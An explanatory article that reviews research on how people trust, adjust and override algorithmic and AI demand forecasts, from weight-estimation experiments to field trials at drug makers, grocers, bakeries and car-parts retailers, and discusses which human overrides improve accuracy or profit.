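People do not always start out suspicious of algorithms. For *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half heard that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The experiment measured the weight on advice:

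weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was attributed to people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs or whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected participants to prefer human advice.

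The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm err, and the 2015 participants who had not seen their algorithm err were also willing to use it. What people compare the algorithm with matters too. In another experiment, which borrowed the airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 of the later Dietvorst paper had not seen any errors when they chose, but they knew the model's average error. Fewer than half of those who could not change its forecasts chose it. Knowing the average error may have put them off, but the studies can't show this because every group knew it.

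Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals who worked in US national security and compared them with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either. Their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people.

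Three events is a small sample, and the advice on one of them was poor, since it gave a 12% chance to something that happened. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. Still, the professionals' behaviour looks more like reluctance to take advice than aversion to algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that experienced people may resist an algorithm because they believe, sometimes correctly, that they know things it cannot take into account, or because they find it unpleasant to admit that it performs better than they do.

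### Showing managers the algorithm's record

In two field experiments on inventory ordering, Lu, Luo and colleagues gave managers information about how well an ordering algorithm had performed (*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*). Both favourable and unfavourable information improved the managers' orders, and unfavourable information improved them more. This is evidence against hiding an algorithm's record for fear that seeing its errors will drive people away. Lu and colleagues attribute the effect to managers' compliance with the algorithm and their own deliberation. The information helped most with products that had low sales and uncertain demand, and it helped weaker managers more than strong ones.

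This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, which measured something else. People in those experiments had to accept or reject the model for a whole round, so they could act on its errors only by abandoning it. Lu and colleagues measured the quality of orders that managers still made themselves. A manager who knows that an algorithm often goes wrong can check its recommendations more carefully and still use it.

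### What carries over to planners and buyers

The biggest difference between the laboratory and a planner's office is that a planner can have information the model lacks. In the maths task the model had every fact that the participants had, so a tight limit on changes did them little harm. But if a buyer learns that the shop across the street is closing and expects to sell 100 more coats than the 400 the tool forecast, a 2% limit lets the buyer add only 8.

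Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes may help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. In an earlier draft, they cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A tight limit would restrict such experts to the small changes. In the same draft, they suggest letting experts change some forecasts by any amount, but the airline experiment shows the risk of doing this when people have no extra information.

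Planners also make the same kind of decision for years, whereas participants in Study 3 completed two rounds in one sitting and learned only their average error. According to the draft, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly after this feedback only among people who had been unable to change the forecasts. That is encouraging, but planners see forecasts for particular products go wrong week after week. Later research has examined how demand planners react to errors labelled as an AI's.

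The participants also had at most a few dollars at stake and nobody to answer to. Being responsible for the outcome could make a buyer want more control over the forecast, or less. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that some people want a decision to be theirs even if it turns out badly, while others are relieved to leave it to an algorithm. Letting professionals make some changes will probably make them more willing to use a tool, but the experiments are a poor guide to how much they should be allowed to change.

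### Whether a tiny adjustment respects the user

Dietvorst and colleagues present their findings as useful to managers who want employees to use algorithms more. A sceptic could read the findings as advice on how to placate employees, since being able to change a forecast by only 2 percentiles gives them almost no control.

The arrangement in the experiments was fair because participants knew how little they could change the forecast. They had to type out a sentence describing their limit before they chose. The groups allowed to make changes also earned more on average. A company that let buyers believe their changes mattered more than they did could not defend its arrangement in the same way.

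Even an openly stated limit can be unfair to someone who knows something important. Sunstein and Gaffe write that people who want agency "prefer to be subjects rather than objects". By that standard, a buyer must be able to affect the order when there is good reason to. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether buyers have that influence, because participants with a tight limit were as content as those with none. A buyer who may remove 8 coats from an order of 400 might feel involved while the tool sends the other 392 to a shop that is about to close. The manager might then blame the buyer for an order the buyer could barely change.

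A tight limit on output overrides is easier to defend if buyers have another way to act on important news, such as an input override to enter the closure into the tool. The company should also hold buyers responsible only for what they could change.

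## Demand planners who adjust AI forecasts

Demand planners can usually change the software's forecasts by any amount, without the limits that Dietvorst and colleagues tested. Planners were adjusting forecasts long before the software used AI, and some of the most detailed evidence on which adjustments help comes from that period.

### Four companies before AI

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied forecast adjustments at the four British-based companies mentioned earlier, three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and a retailer. At the manufacturers, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast improved it much more often than raising it did.

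An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 SKUs. Each forecast looked one period ahead, which was a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer. Staff changed 19% of the forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin give a much higher average for the companies, 75%. The overall share is lower because the retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts and changed few of them. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after staff changed the forecast.

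| Change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts reduced both the average and the median error. When manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the average rose, probably because a minority of the increases made forecasts much worse.

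Percentage errors exaggerate this damage somewhat. If a company forecasts 150 units and sells 50, the error is 200%, but if it forecasts 50 and sells 150, the error is only 67%. Increases still look worse than decreases on a simpler test, which is whether planners moved the software's forecast in the right direction. At the manufacturers, they did so for 55% of the smaller half of increases and 74% of the larger half, compared with 63% and 79% for decreases. At the retailer, only 36% of the smaller increases were in the right direction.

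Overall, the manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if staff had made only the decreases, they would have cut the average error by more than 20 points on the forecasts they lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they actually changed, the reduction would have been about 9 points, still more than twice the actual reduction. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend banning increases, since planners sometimes have good reason to expect higher sales.

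### Tinkering and optimism

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because it takes nerve to make them. A planner who doubles a forecast and is wrong may have to explain the mistake to senior managers, so planners tend to make such changes only when they have solid information. If so, telling planners to make bigger changes wouldn't help, because the benefit comes from the information.

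Small changes do little harm to accuracy but take time. The pharmaceutical company's 17 forecast review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then tire and accept the rest. Fildes and Goodwin also describe an illusion of control, in which planners put skill and effort into adjusting forecasts and come to believe that they can predict random movements in sales. They can usually find a story to explain each movement, which gives them a reason for another adjustment.

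Fildes and Goodwin mainly attribute the poor record of increases to optimism. Planners hear about promotions from colleagues in sales and marketing, who are often enthusiastic about them. At the manufacturers, 43% of the increases that followed a wrong-way adjustment were also in the wrong direction. Such repeated errors should have been rare if planners had been right about a promotion but expected its effect too early. At the retailer, some of the apparent optimism came from forecasters who typed in the stock they wanted to hold instead of the sales they expected.

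Planners can also misjudge a promotion without being optimistic. *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, by Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, reports two experiments in which forecasters saw a statistical forecast, the average effect of past promotions, and other details whose predictive value was zero or unknown. These details led forecasters to depart from the average effect.

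Suppose 20 past promotions raised sales by 50% on average, and then the latest one raised them by 80%. Including it moves the average only to about 51%, so a forecaster who expects another 80% is giving one result far too much weight. News that a celebrity will appear in the advertising is harder to assess. The celebrity may well increase sales, but some of the past promotions may have had celebrities too, in which case the average already includes part of the effect.

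### Repeating a bad adjustment

Planners find out within weeks when a short-range forecast has gone badly wrong, so one might expect them to learn from their worst mistakes. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, tested this on more than 18,000 adjustments to monthly forecasts at a multinational drug company. They compared each adjustment with the one that would have made the forecast exactly right:

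β = (planner's forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120. A planner who enters 110 has a β of 0.5, and one who enters 120 has a β of 1. Any β between 0 and 2 means the adjustment improved the forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues call a β below −1 or above 3 a big loss. The planner's error is then more than twice the software's, as it would be here if the planner entered 70 or 170.

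Only 49% of the adjustments improved the forecast, and 25% were big losses. After a big loss, 33% of the next adjustments to the same product were also big losses, compared with 23% after other adjustments. Managers who had raised a forecast far too high one month were more likely than usual to raise the next one too, often by a lot.

Petropoulos and colleagues considered several explanations. One was that managers had foreseen a real event but expected it too early. In that case, the software should have made unusually large errors when the event happened, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual. The high cost of running out of a drug might explain steady, moderate increases, but it does not explain rare, very large changes well. That leaves the possibility that managers relied on poor information, or misread it, and kept doing so after sales had proved them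 wrong.

These managers had said in a questionnaire that they reviewed their past performance. Giving planners the sales figures may therefore not be enough for feedback to teach them when to override, as Berger and colleagues suggest it can.

### Thirty million grocery forecasts

The software in these older studies used fairly simple statistical methods. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who adjusted forecasts from an AI system. A large European grocery retailer and its AI supplier provided 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. The researchers used machine learning to find which facts about a product and a day best predicted whether a planner would change the forecast, and which best predicted whether the change would improve it.

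Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by the university where two of the researchers worked. Price, freshness and discounts most influenced whether they intervened; for example, they paid more attention to expensive products. Half of the changes improved the forecast, but on average the changes did not make forecasts more accurate. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were often inaccurate. Large decreases were less common and generally more accurate.

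Planners sometimes adjusted forecasts for weather or a discount that the AI had already taken into account. For example, the AI might expect a discount to raise strawberry sales from 100 boxes to 150. A planner who sees only the 150 might add another 50 for the discount. If the discount does sell 50 more boxes, the adjusted forecast of 200 will be 50 too high. A tool that listed the discount among its reasons could prevent this mistake. Khosrowabadi and colleagues recommend helping planners understand how the system makes its forecasts, but they didn't test whether this would improve adjustments.

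Planners did better when they had private information, such as news of a local event or a competitor's actions. KLU reports that changes made in such cases had a more than 70% chance of improving the forecast, though its summary doesn't explain how the researchers identified those cases.

### Whether the name "AI" matters

Planners might also treat a forecast differently just because an AI made it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a conventional forecasting model with an AI system. They compared how people adjusted forecasts from the two kinds of model, both when the forecasts were poor and when they were improving.

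In the laboratory and at the retailer, people adjusted forecasts sensibly. They lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. But they made larger corrections to poor forecasts if those forecasts came from an AI. Aloysius, one of the researchers, suggests that people expect more from AI because it uses more data and more complex methods, so they are more disappointed when it does badly.

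McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that the AI label had no significant effect of its own on how much people adjusted forecasts in the laboratory, but that the retailer's staff made significantly larger changes to the AI's forecasts than to the old model's. The laboratory is better evidence about the label itself, because the retailer had changed its software as well as what staff called it. Staff might have made larger changes because the new system was unfamiliar or made different kinds of errors.

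A large correction can be the right one. If forecasts run 20% too high, a planner should lower them, whatever their source. But if an AI and a conventional model make the same errors, the same correction is best for both, so people who correct the AI's forecasts more must be correcting at least one of the two by the wrong amount.

Planners who make smaller changes as a system improves have not permanently given up on it after seeing it err. This is more encouraging than what Dietvorst and colleagues found in their 2015 experiments. But the managers at the drug company seemed to learn little from the errors they had introduced themselves.

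Aloysius advises planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't, such as a strike at a supplier. That is good advice if the system is otherwise sound. If its forecasts are 20% too high every week, someone needs to correct them even without a special event, preferably by fixing the software. Brau adds that overreacting to a new AI system can make stock levels more volatile, which usually raises costs and causes more stockouts.

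### New products and long horizons

In the company records, planners chose which forecasts to change, so selection bias could distort comparisons between kinds of adjustment. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* by randomly assigning 1,888 SKUs to different levels of human involvement. The study took place at a multinational consumer-goods company that used an AI system and 15 experienced forecasters to forecast demand from one of China's largest online retailers.

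The system produced each forecast in six steps. For 873 SKUs, it worked alone. For 746, forecasters could intervene in the two steps that estimated the retailer's share of demand and set the weights given to the supplier's own forecast and the retailer's. For the other 269, they could intervene in all six steps, including the final review. Their changes were therefore mainly input overrides, though in the last group they could also change the output at the end. The forecasters did not know they were in an experiment comparing these arrangements.

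The table shows average forecast errors as a fraction of actual sales. New products are those launched in the previous six months.

| Product and horizon | AI alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

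With new products, involving people in all six steps roughly doubled the error, while involving them in two made no significant difference. With established products, involving people helped. Involving them in two steps worked best at two weeks, and involving them in all six worked best at 13 weeks, where it halved the error.

Revilla and colleagues argue that people can recognise unusual changes when a product has a long sales history to compare them with. In the short term, people tend to overreact to random movements. When a product has little history, people have little to compare changes with, while the AI can still use patterns from other products.

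The evidence for these explanations is limited. The results come from a single week at the end of a 50-week period, in spring 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shopping. The six-step group had only about 70 new products, if they were as common there as in the whole sample. The paper's definition of the 13-week error is also hard to follow, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between horizons.

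*Predictably Unpredictable?* reports a different result for Canyon Bicycles' new products, which have no sales history. A machine-learning forecast had an error 24% lower than the experts' forecasts. Combining the experts' forecasts with machine learning cut the error by a further 14%, so the experts still knew something useful.

People may predict demand for a new bicycle better than for a new household product. How the companies used people's judgment could matter too. At Canyon, experts supplied forecasts to the combined method, while the forecasters in China could change the AI's calculations directly. Brau and colleagues likewise found that planners' judgment was more useful for training a model than for adjusting its forecasts. The Chinese experiment is therefore weak evidence against asking people about new products, but it is a reason for caution about letting them change every step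 of the AI's calculations.

### Fewer errors and lower sales at a bakery

Even if a company knows which adjustments reduce errors, it may not want to prevent all the others. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery business that introduced an AI sales forecast. Staff quickly began to rely on the AI and forecast errors fell, but errors rose when staff overrode it.

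The bakery's system aimed to reduce forecast errors and therefore overproduction, but its forecasts got lower over time, and sales fell with them. Accuracy alone would have been a reason to discourage overrides, but it didn't account for this decline.

If a bakery bakes too little because the forecast was too low, it can sell out, and the forecast can look perfect because sales match it. The same is true of any stockout. If the AI then learns from recorded sales without allowing for customers who found nothing left, its next forecast may also be too low. Staff could prevent this by adding some loaves when the shelves have been empty by noon, even if they sometimes have bread left over.

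Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the forecast with the smallest error doesn't necessarily produce the best business result. Their evidence doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall in sales, since other things at the bakery could have changed over almost six years. It also doesn't show that more overrides would have raised profits, which depend on the cost of unsold loaves as well.

### Which changes should a company trust?

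Most of the studies found that planners are better at lowering forecasts than at raising them, but the results for large changes differ. At the manufacturers that Fildes and Goodwin studied, larger changes tended to be more useful. At the drug company, the largest quarter of changes did worst, with errors about 7% higher than the software's, while small changes made almost no difference. At the grocery retailer, large decreases helped but large increases often didn't.

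The researchers measured size differently, which might explain some of this. Large changes may also be harder to make at some companies than at others. The manufacturers agreed their forecasts in meetings where marketing, sales and production staff could challenge a planner who lacked good evidence. If one person can double a forecast without explaining it to anyone, the size of the change is a weaker sign of how good the information is.

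Another disagreement is over whether planners can at least get the direction of an adjustment right. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), which draws on more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies, finds that they can, and that they judge the size of decreases well but the size of increases badly. The paper proposes a method that uses planners' judgment where it is strong and limits their involvement elsewhere. The method was about as accurate as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent on planning by 38%.

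A method that relies on planners to choose the direction of an adjustment could do badly at companies like those in the older study, where about a third of the manufacturers' increases and half of the retailer's were in the wrong direction. Before adopting such a method, a company should check its records to see how often its planners get the direction right.

### What to show a supervisor

In some companies, a supervisor chooses between the planner's forecast and the software's. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, ran two experiments on what information would help supervisors choose. In the first, participants playing the supervisor saw the overall likelihood that an adjustment would improve a forecast. Their choices were still over-optimistic and anchored on the mean, meaning they stayed too close to an average.

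The overall share of a planner's changes that improve the forecast gives a supervisor little help with a particular forecast. Suppose the share is 50% overall, but 75% for large decreases and 30% for large increases. The overall figure gives no reason to prefer the AI's forecast or the planner's. If helpful and harmful changes affect accuracy by similar amounts, the separate figures are a reason to accept the large decreases and reject the large increases.

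In the second experiment, participants saw separate rates based on the direction and size of the change. With the amount of detail held constant, they did not use the guidance significantly more when the rates were further apart. But when the rates were far apart, more detail made participants use the guidance more. A company whose planners are much better at some changes than others therefore has reason to show supervisors a detailed breakdown.

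Supervisors also need to know the planner's reasons. A 30% success rate for large increases is a good reason to doubt an increase based only on optimism, but a much weaker one when the planner has just learned that a rival shop is closing, because most of the past increases may have had no such news to support them.

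## Stock decisions by car-parts buyers and supermarket managers

A car-parts shop can stock only a small fraction of the parts its customers might ask for. A single car model contains about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* Most parts sell rarely, and a customer whose car won't start will go to another shop instead of waiting for a delivery. Buyers can therefore lose money by keeping parts nobody wants or by dropping parts somebody urgently needs. Buyers' overrides lowered profit in one of two field trials and raised it in the other.

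### Buyers who kept slow-selling parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied an American car-parts retailer that had introduced a tool to flag slow-selling parts for removal. The tool forecast demand for each part in each shop from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. Buyers could override the tool, and they kept more than half of the flagged parts on the shelves. The company wanted to know whether the buyers had information the tool lacked or were just too proud to follow its recommendations.

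For 12 months, the retailer carried out the buyers' overrides in most shops but followed the tool in about 15% of them, chosen at random separately for each part. This allowed a comparison of the same part in different shops, so it didn't matter that buyers chose which recommendations to reject. The trial covered more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 shops.

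Honouring the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. This figure is for the parts in the trial, since a shop could follow the tool for one part and the buyers for another. It may understate the harm, because measuring profit part by part leaves out what else a shop could have sold in the space a slow-selling part took up.

George Mason University reports that overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market. They lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority. The retailer would probably have done better by accepting overrides only for growth-stage parts than by accepting all of them or none.

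### What suppliers tell buyers

Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that buyers get private information about new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which orders them from the original manufacturers, such as Bosch. These manufacturers, which also supply the retailer, therefore know how often customers need a part well before the retailer has much sales history for it. Buyers said in interviews that they discuss this with suppliers all the time.

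Suppose a retailer sold only two water pumps last year for a three-year-old car model. A tool that relies on past sales might flag the pump for removal. But a supplier tells the buyer that dealerships have been ordering unusually large numbers of them. The buyer keeps the pump, expecting owners to come to the retailer once their warranties run out. By the time the car is ten years old, the retailer has its own sales figures, and the supplier's news adds much less.

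This fits the results for new parts, but the trial didn't measure what each buyer knew. It also doesn't explain why buyers kept so many older parts that the tool was right to remove. They may have been too optimistic or disliked telling customers that a part was out of stock, and the results would look the same either way.

### Letting buyers change the forecast

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a test of input overrides at a spare-parts chain. Buyers could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to plan stock. For a comparison group of parts, the algorithm used its own forecast. Letting buyers change the forecast raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

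The trial covered 17,476 parts from 96 suppliers and involved 24 buyers. The two groups of parts had similar margins, previous stock levels and supplier sizes. The buyers changed the forecast for about 80% of established parts, typically by a modest amount.

Kesavan and colleagues expected overrides to help most where buyers had the motivation, opportunity and ability to improve on the algorithm. They used a part's gross margin as a sign of motivation, its life-cycle stage as a sign of opportunity, and the size of its supplier as a sign of ability. The gains were larger for high-margin parts, growth-stage parts and parts from large suppliers.

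Parts are ranked here by gross margin, which is the number of units sold in the previous year multiplied by the profit on each. The top tenth of parts earned 62% of the total gross margin. About two thirds of the net gain from buyers' overrides came from this tenth, and 97% came from the top fifth. Lower down, overrides made little difference or did harm, and they clearly reduced profit for parts ranked between 20% and 40% from the bottom.

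The retailer could therefore have let buyers change forecasts for only the top 30% of parts and kept the whole gain, while saving the buyers a lot of work. It might have gained slightly more by avoiding the harmful changes. This estimate relies on choosing the best groups after seeing the results, so the retailer should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new data.

The difference isn't necessarily due to motivation, because the same improvement in a forecast is worth more money on a part that earns more, even if the buyer tries no harder. But buyers also made larger changes to high-margin established parts than to low-margin ones, 17% on average compared with 13%, and their changes made forecasts for high-margin parts clearly more accurate. This suggests that they put more thought into the parts that mattered most.

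The product's stage made the biggest difference. In an analysis of all three characteristics together, the extra benefit for growth-stage parts was about ten times that for parts from large suppliers. However, this estimate is based on only 521 growth-stage parts, a small share of the range.

The benefit for large suppliers' parts fits the idea that buyers learn from their suppliers, since a large supplier probably has more to tell them. In the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert*, Steele says that managers with close vendor relationships may receive information that analytics models lack. But buyers might also know large suppliers' products better because they handle more of them.

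### More profit without better forecasts

The 2025 trial measured forecast errors as well as profit. The table shows the mean squared error for each group of parts, adjusted for the number of shops under review. A lower number means a more accurate forecast.

| Parts | Algorithm alone | With buyers' changes | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
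| Growth-stage | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| From small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

Buyers cut the error for growth-stage parts by more than half. They barely changed the average error for established parts, but they still raised profit on those with high margins. Within that average, errors seem to have fallen for high-margin parts and risen for low-margin ones, although neither change was certain. The low-margin parts earned so little that any extra errors there had no detectable effect on profit.

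Suppose a buyer's overrides reduce the forecast error by 5 units on an alternator that earns £40 per unit and increase it by 5 units on a bulb that earns £1. The average error stays the same, but the improvement on the alternator is worth much more than the mistake on the bulb costs. A manager who judged the buyer by forecast value added, counting both parts equally, would conclude that the overrides achieved nothing.

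Kesavan and colleagues also examined which kind of forecast error the buyers corrected. If an algorithm's forecasts are always 10 units too high, a buyer can improve them by subtracting 10 every time, but a programmer could build the same correction into the algorithm. Forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low are harder to correct, because the buyer has to know which are which.

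Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are 10 units too high for half of the parts and 10 too low for the rest, so its mean squared error is 100. A buyer changes every forecast by 6 units. If every change is in the right direction, each error falls to 4 and the mean squared error to 16. If the buyer guesses the direction at random, half the errors fall to 4 but the others rise to 16, and the mean squared error rises to 136. The buyer has to get the direction right more than 65% of the time to improve the forecasts.

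In general, if ε is the algorithm's error and η is the buyer's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The buyer's changes add their own variance, var(η), so they reduce the total variance only if they offset enough of the algorithm's errors, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½var(η). A buyer with some private information can therefore make forecasts worse if the rest of their changes are too random.

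In the trial, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance of the errors by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,769. The buyers knew something about which forecasts were wrong. They weren't just raising or lowering every forecast, since the average change was only 0.32. This is better evidence of useful knowledge than interviews can provide, but the knowledge need not all be private information, because a buyer could also notice a pattern in the sales data that a better algorithm would have found.

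### Why the two trials disagree

Because the trials differed in several other ways, they don't establish that companies should let buyers change a tool's inputs but not its outputs.

| | 2020 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers changed | The decision to remove a part | The forecast behind the stock plan |
| Parts | Those the tool had flagged as slow sellers | A range that included the highest earners |
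| Direction of overrides | Towards keeping more parts | Towards higher or lower forecasts |
| Comparison | The same part in different shops | Different parts |
| Average effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect for growth-stage parts | Gain of more than 23% | Much larger gain than for established parts |

The trials probably took place at the same retailer, but the published accounts don't confirm this, and neither paper's abstract names the company. Kesavan and Kushwaha worked on both trials, and after the 2020 trial George Mason University reported that they were working with the retailer on further experiments. Even if the retailer was the same, the algorithm may have improved between the trials, and the buyers may have learned from how their earlier overrides turned out.

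An input override could well work better. A buyer who hears that a part will sell well can raise its forecast, and the algorithm can still work out which shops should stock it. If the buyer instead rejects the part's removal from 400 shops, it stays in all of them, including those where few people own the right car. The buyer must also estimate how much the part will sell, and wanting to offer a full range doesn't justify a higher estimate, although a determined buyer could still enter one that is too high. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the general idea, arguing that people who forecast worse than an algorithm can still improve its predictions when it uses their judgment as an input.

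But much of the reversal could come from the choice of parts rather than the type of override. The 2020 tool flagged parts because they performed poorly, so most probably ranked low on gross margin. In the 2025 trial, buyers' changes also had no effect on profit for most low-margin parts and reduced it for some. The gains came mainly from high-margin parts, which the 2020 tool had little reason to flag. The two trials' results may therefore differ very little for similar parts.

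The direction of the overrides differed between the trials. Buyers in the 2020 trial could override a removal only by keeping the part, which meant holding more stock than the tool advised. In the 2025 trial, the average change was close to zero although individual changes varied widely, so buyers must have both raised and lowered forecasts. The manufacturers Fildes and Goodwin studied were much better at lowering forecasts than at raising them, but buyers in the 2020 trial had no chance to show the same skill.

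A larger share of new products can't explain the better result in 2025, because growth-stage parts made up only 3% of that trial and buyers also raised profit on established parts with high margins. To find out whether input overrides are better, a company would have to randomly assign one of the two kinds of control to each of a set of similar parts. Neither trial did this. In both trials, buyers were most useful for new parts, and this finding is more convincing because the trials were so different.

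### Pressure from shop owners

Some overrides serve the interests of people other than the buyer. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole studied this at an unnamed car-parts retailer, possibly the one already mentioned, and describe their findings in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, sponsored the research. The retailer offered nearly half a million parts, but an average shop could stock only about 25,000. A model recommended which parts each shop should carry, and a handful of managers could override it.

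Managers overrode 48% of the recommendations in the product category that Choi and colleagues examined. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases, either accepting a good recommendation or correcting a bad one. In about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved, and in 38% they overrode the model when they probably should not have.

About four in five overrides were therefore unnecessary. Taken at face value, these figures imply that accepting every recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time. But they count every decision equally, so they don't show how much profit the overrides gained or lost.

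Managers did better with new products and with parts whose demand was volatile, but they were only slightly more likely to override the model for these parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, so managers who overrode 48% of recommendations for the older part would override about 50% for the new one. They seem to have had useful knowledge about new parts without being very selective about when to use it.

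The retailer supplied both its own shops and independently owned ones. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both. Only 7% of their overrides for company shops were decisions not to stock a part the model recommended, compared with 37% for independent shops. The independent owners were more worried about cash and regarded the model as a way to sell them more parts. Managers tended to give in to them, often leaving out parts that would probably have sold.

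Choi and colleagues treat this as a problem of misaligned incentives. From the retailer's point of view, the overrides led to worse stocking decisions. But an independent owner who pays for a part and then waits a year to sell it has less money for wages and other stock. The model may predict the sale correctly and still recommend a part the owner can't afford.

Training managers to trust the model wouldn't solve this problem. Choi and colleagues suggest selling on consignment, so the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. This would remove much of the owner's reason to refuse the part, though the retailer would have to pay for the unsold stock. Alternatively, the retailer could set a cash limit for each independent shop and have the tool select the best range within that limit.

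AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023) reports that the retailer's specialists, whose job was to plan which parts shops should carry, made worse decisions than its generalists. It also says that the value of human intervention depends greatly on whether people can obtain varied information that the model can't capture. Generalists may get more of this information through their other work.

### Orders that managers moved to quieter days

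In supermarkets, the person who changes an order often has to handle its delivery too. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined managers' orders at five stores of a supermarket chain whose software recommended orders for each product. Across 19,417 product-store combinations, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

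Suppose the software plans deliveries of 60 cases on Thursday and 180 on Saturday, but staff can unpack only 120 cases a day without overtime. The manager orders 60 of the Saturday cases for Thursday instead. Holding these cases for two extra days costs 10p each, or £6 in total. Unpacking them on Saturday would have cost 40p a case in overtime, or £24. The change saves the store £18, but software that counts only holding costs will record a loss of £6.

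The figures are invented, but van Donselaar and colleagues found a similar omission. The system ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the sales the store could gain by keeping its shelves better stocked. Managers seemed to take both into account. Whether they moved an order depended on factors such as the size of a delivery case compared with demand, the spare shelf space and the uncertainty of demand.

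To improve the software, Van Donselaar and colleagues developed a method that learned from these patterns in the managers' changes and then adjusted the automatic orders itself. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same amount of stock. It drew on management coefficients theory, which holds that managers' decisions are often sensible on average but inconsistent from day to day. A rule based on their usual behaviour can apply what is sensible every time.

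A chain that had banned overrides would have lost this benefit and never discovered the omission. Automating the managers' usual changes is also better than having them correct the same mistake every week. The managers can then spend their time on things the software still has no data on, such as a broken freezer.

Before a company adds such a goal to its software, it should check whose costs the goal reduces. The supermarket chain pays its own staff, so saving their time benefits the company as well as the manager. The independent shop owners wanted to protect their own cash, and doing so could reduce the retailer's sales. In that case, the company has to decide whose interests the tool should serve before anyone can judge whether an override was a mistake.

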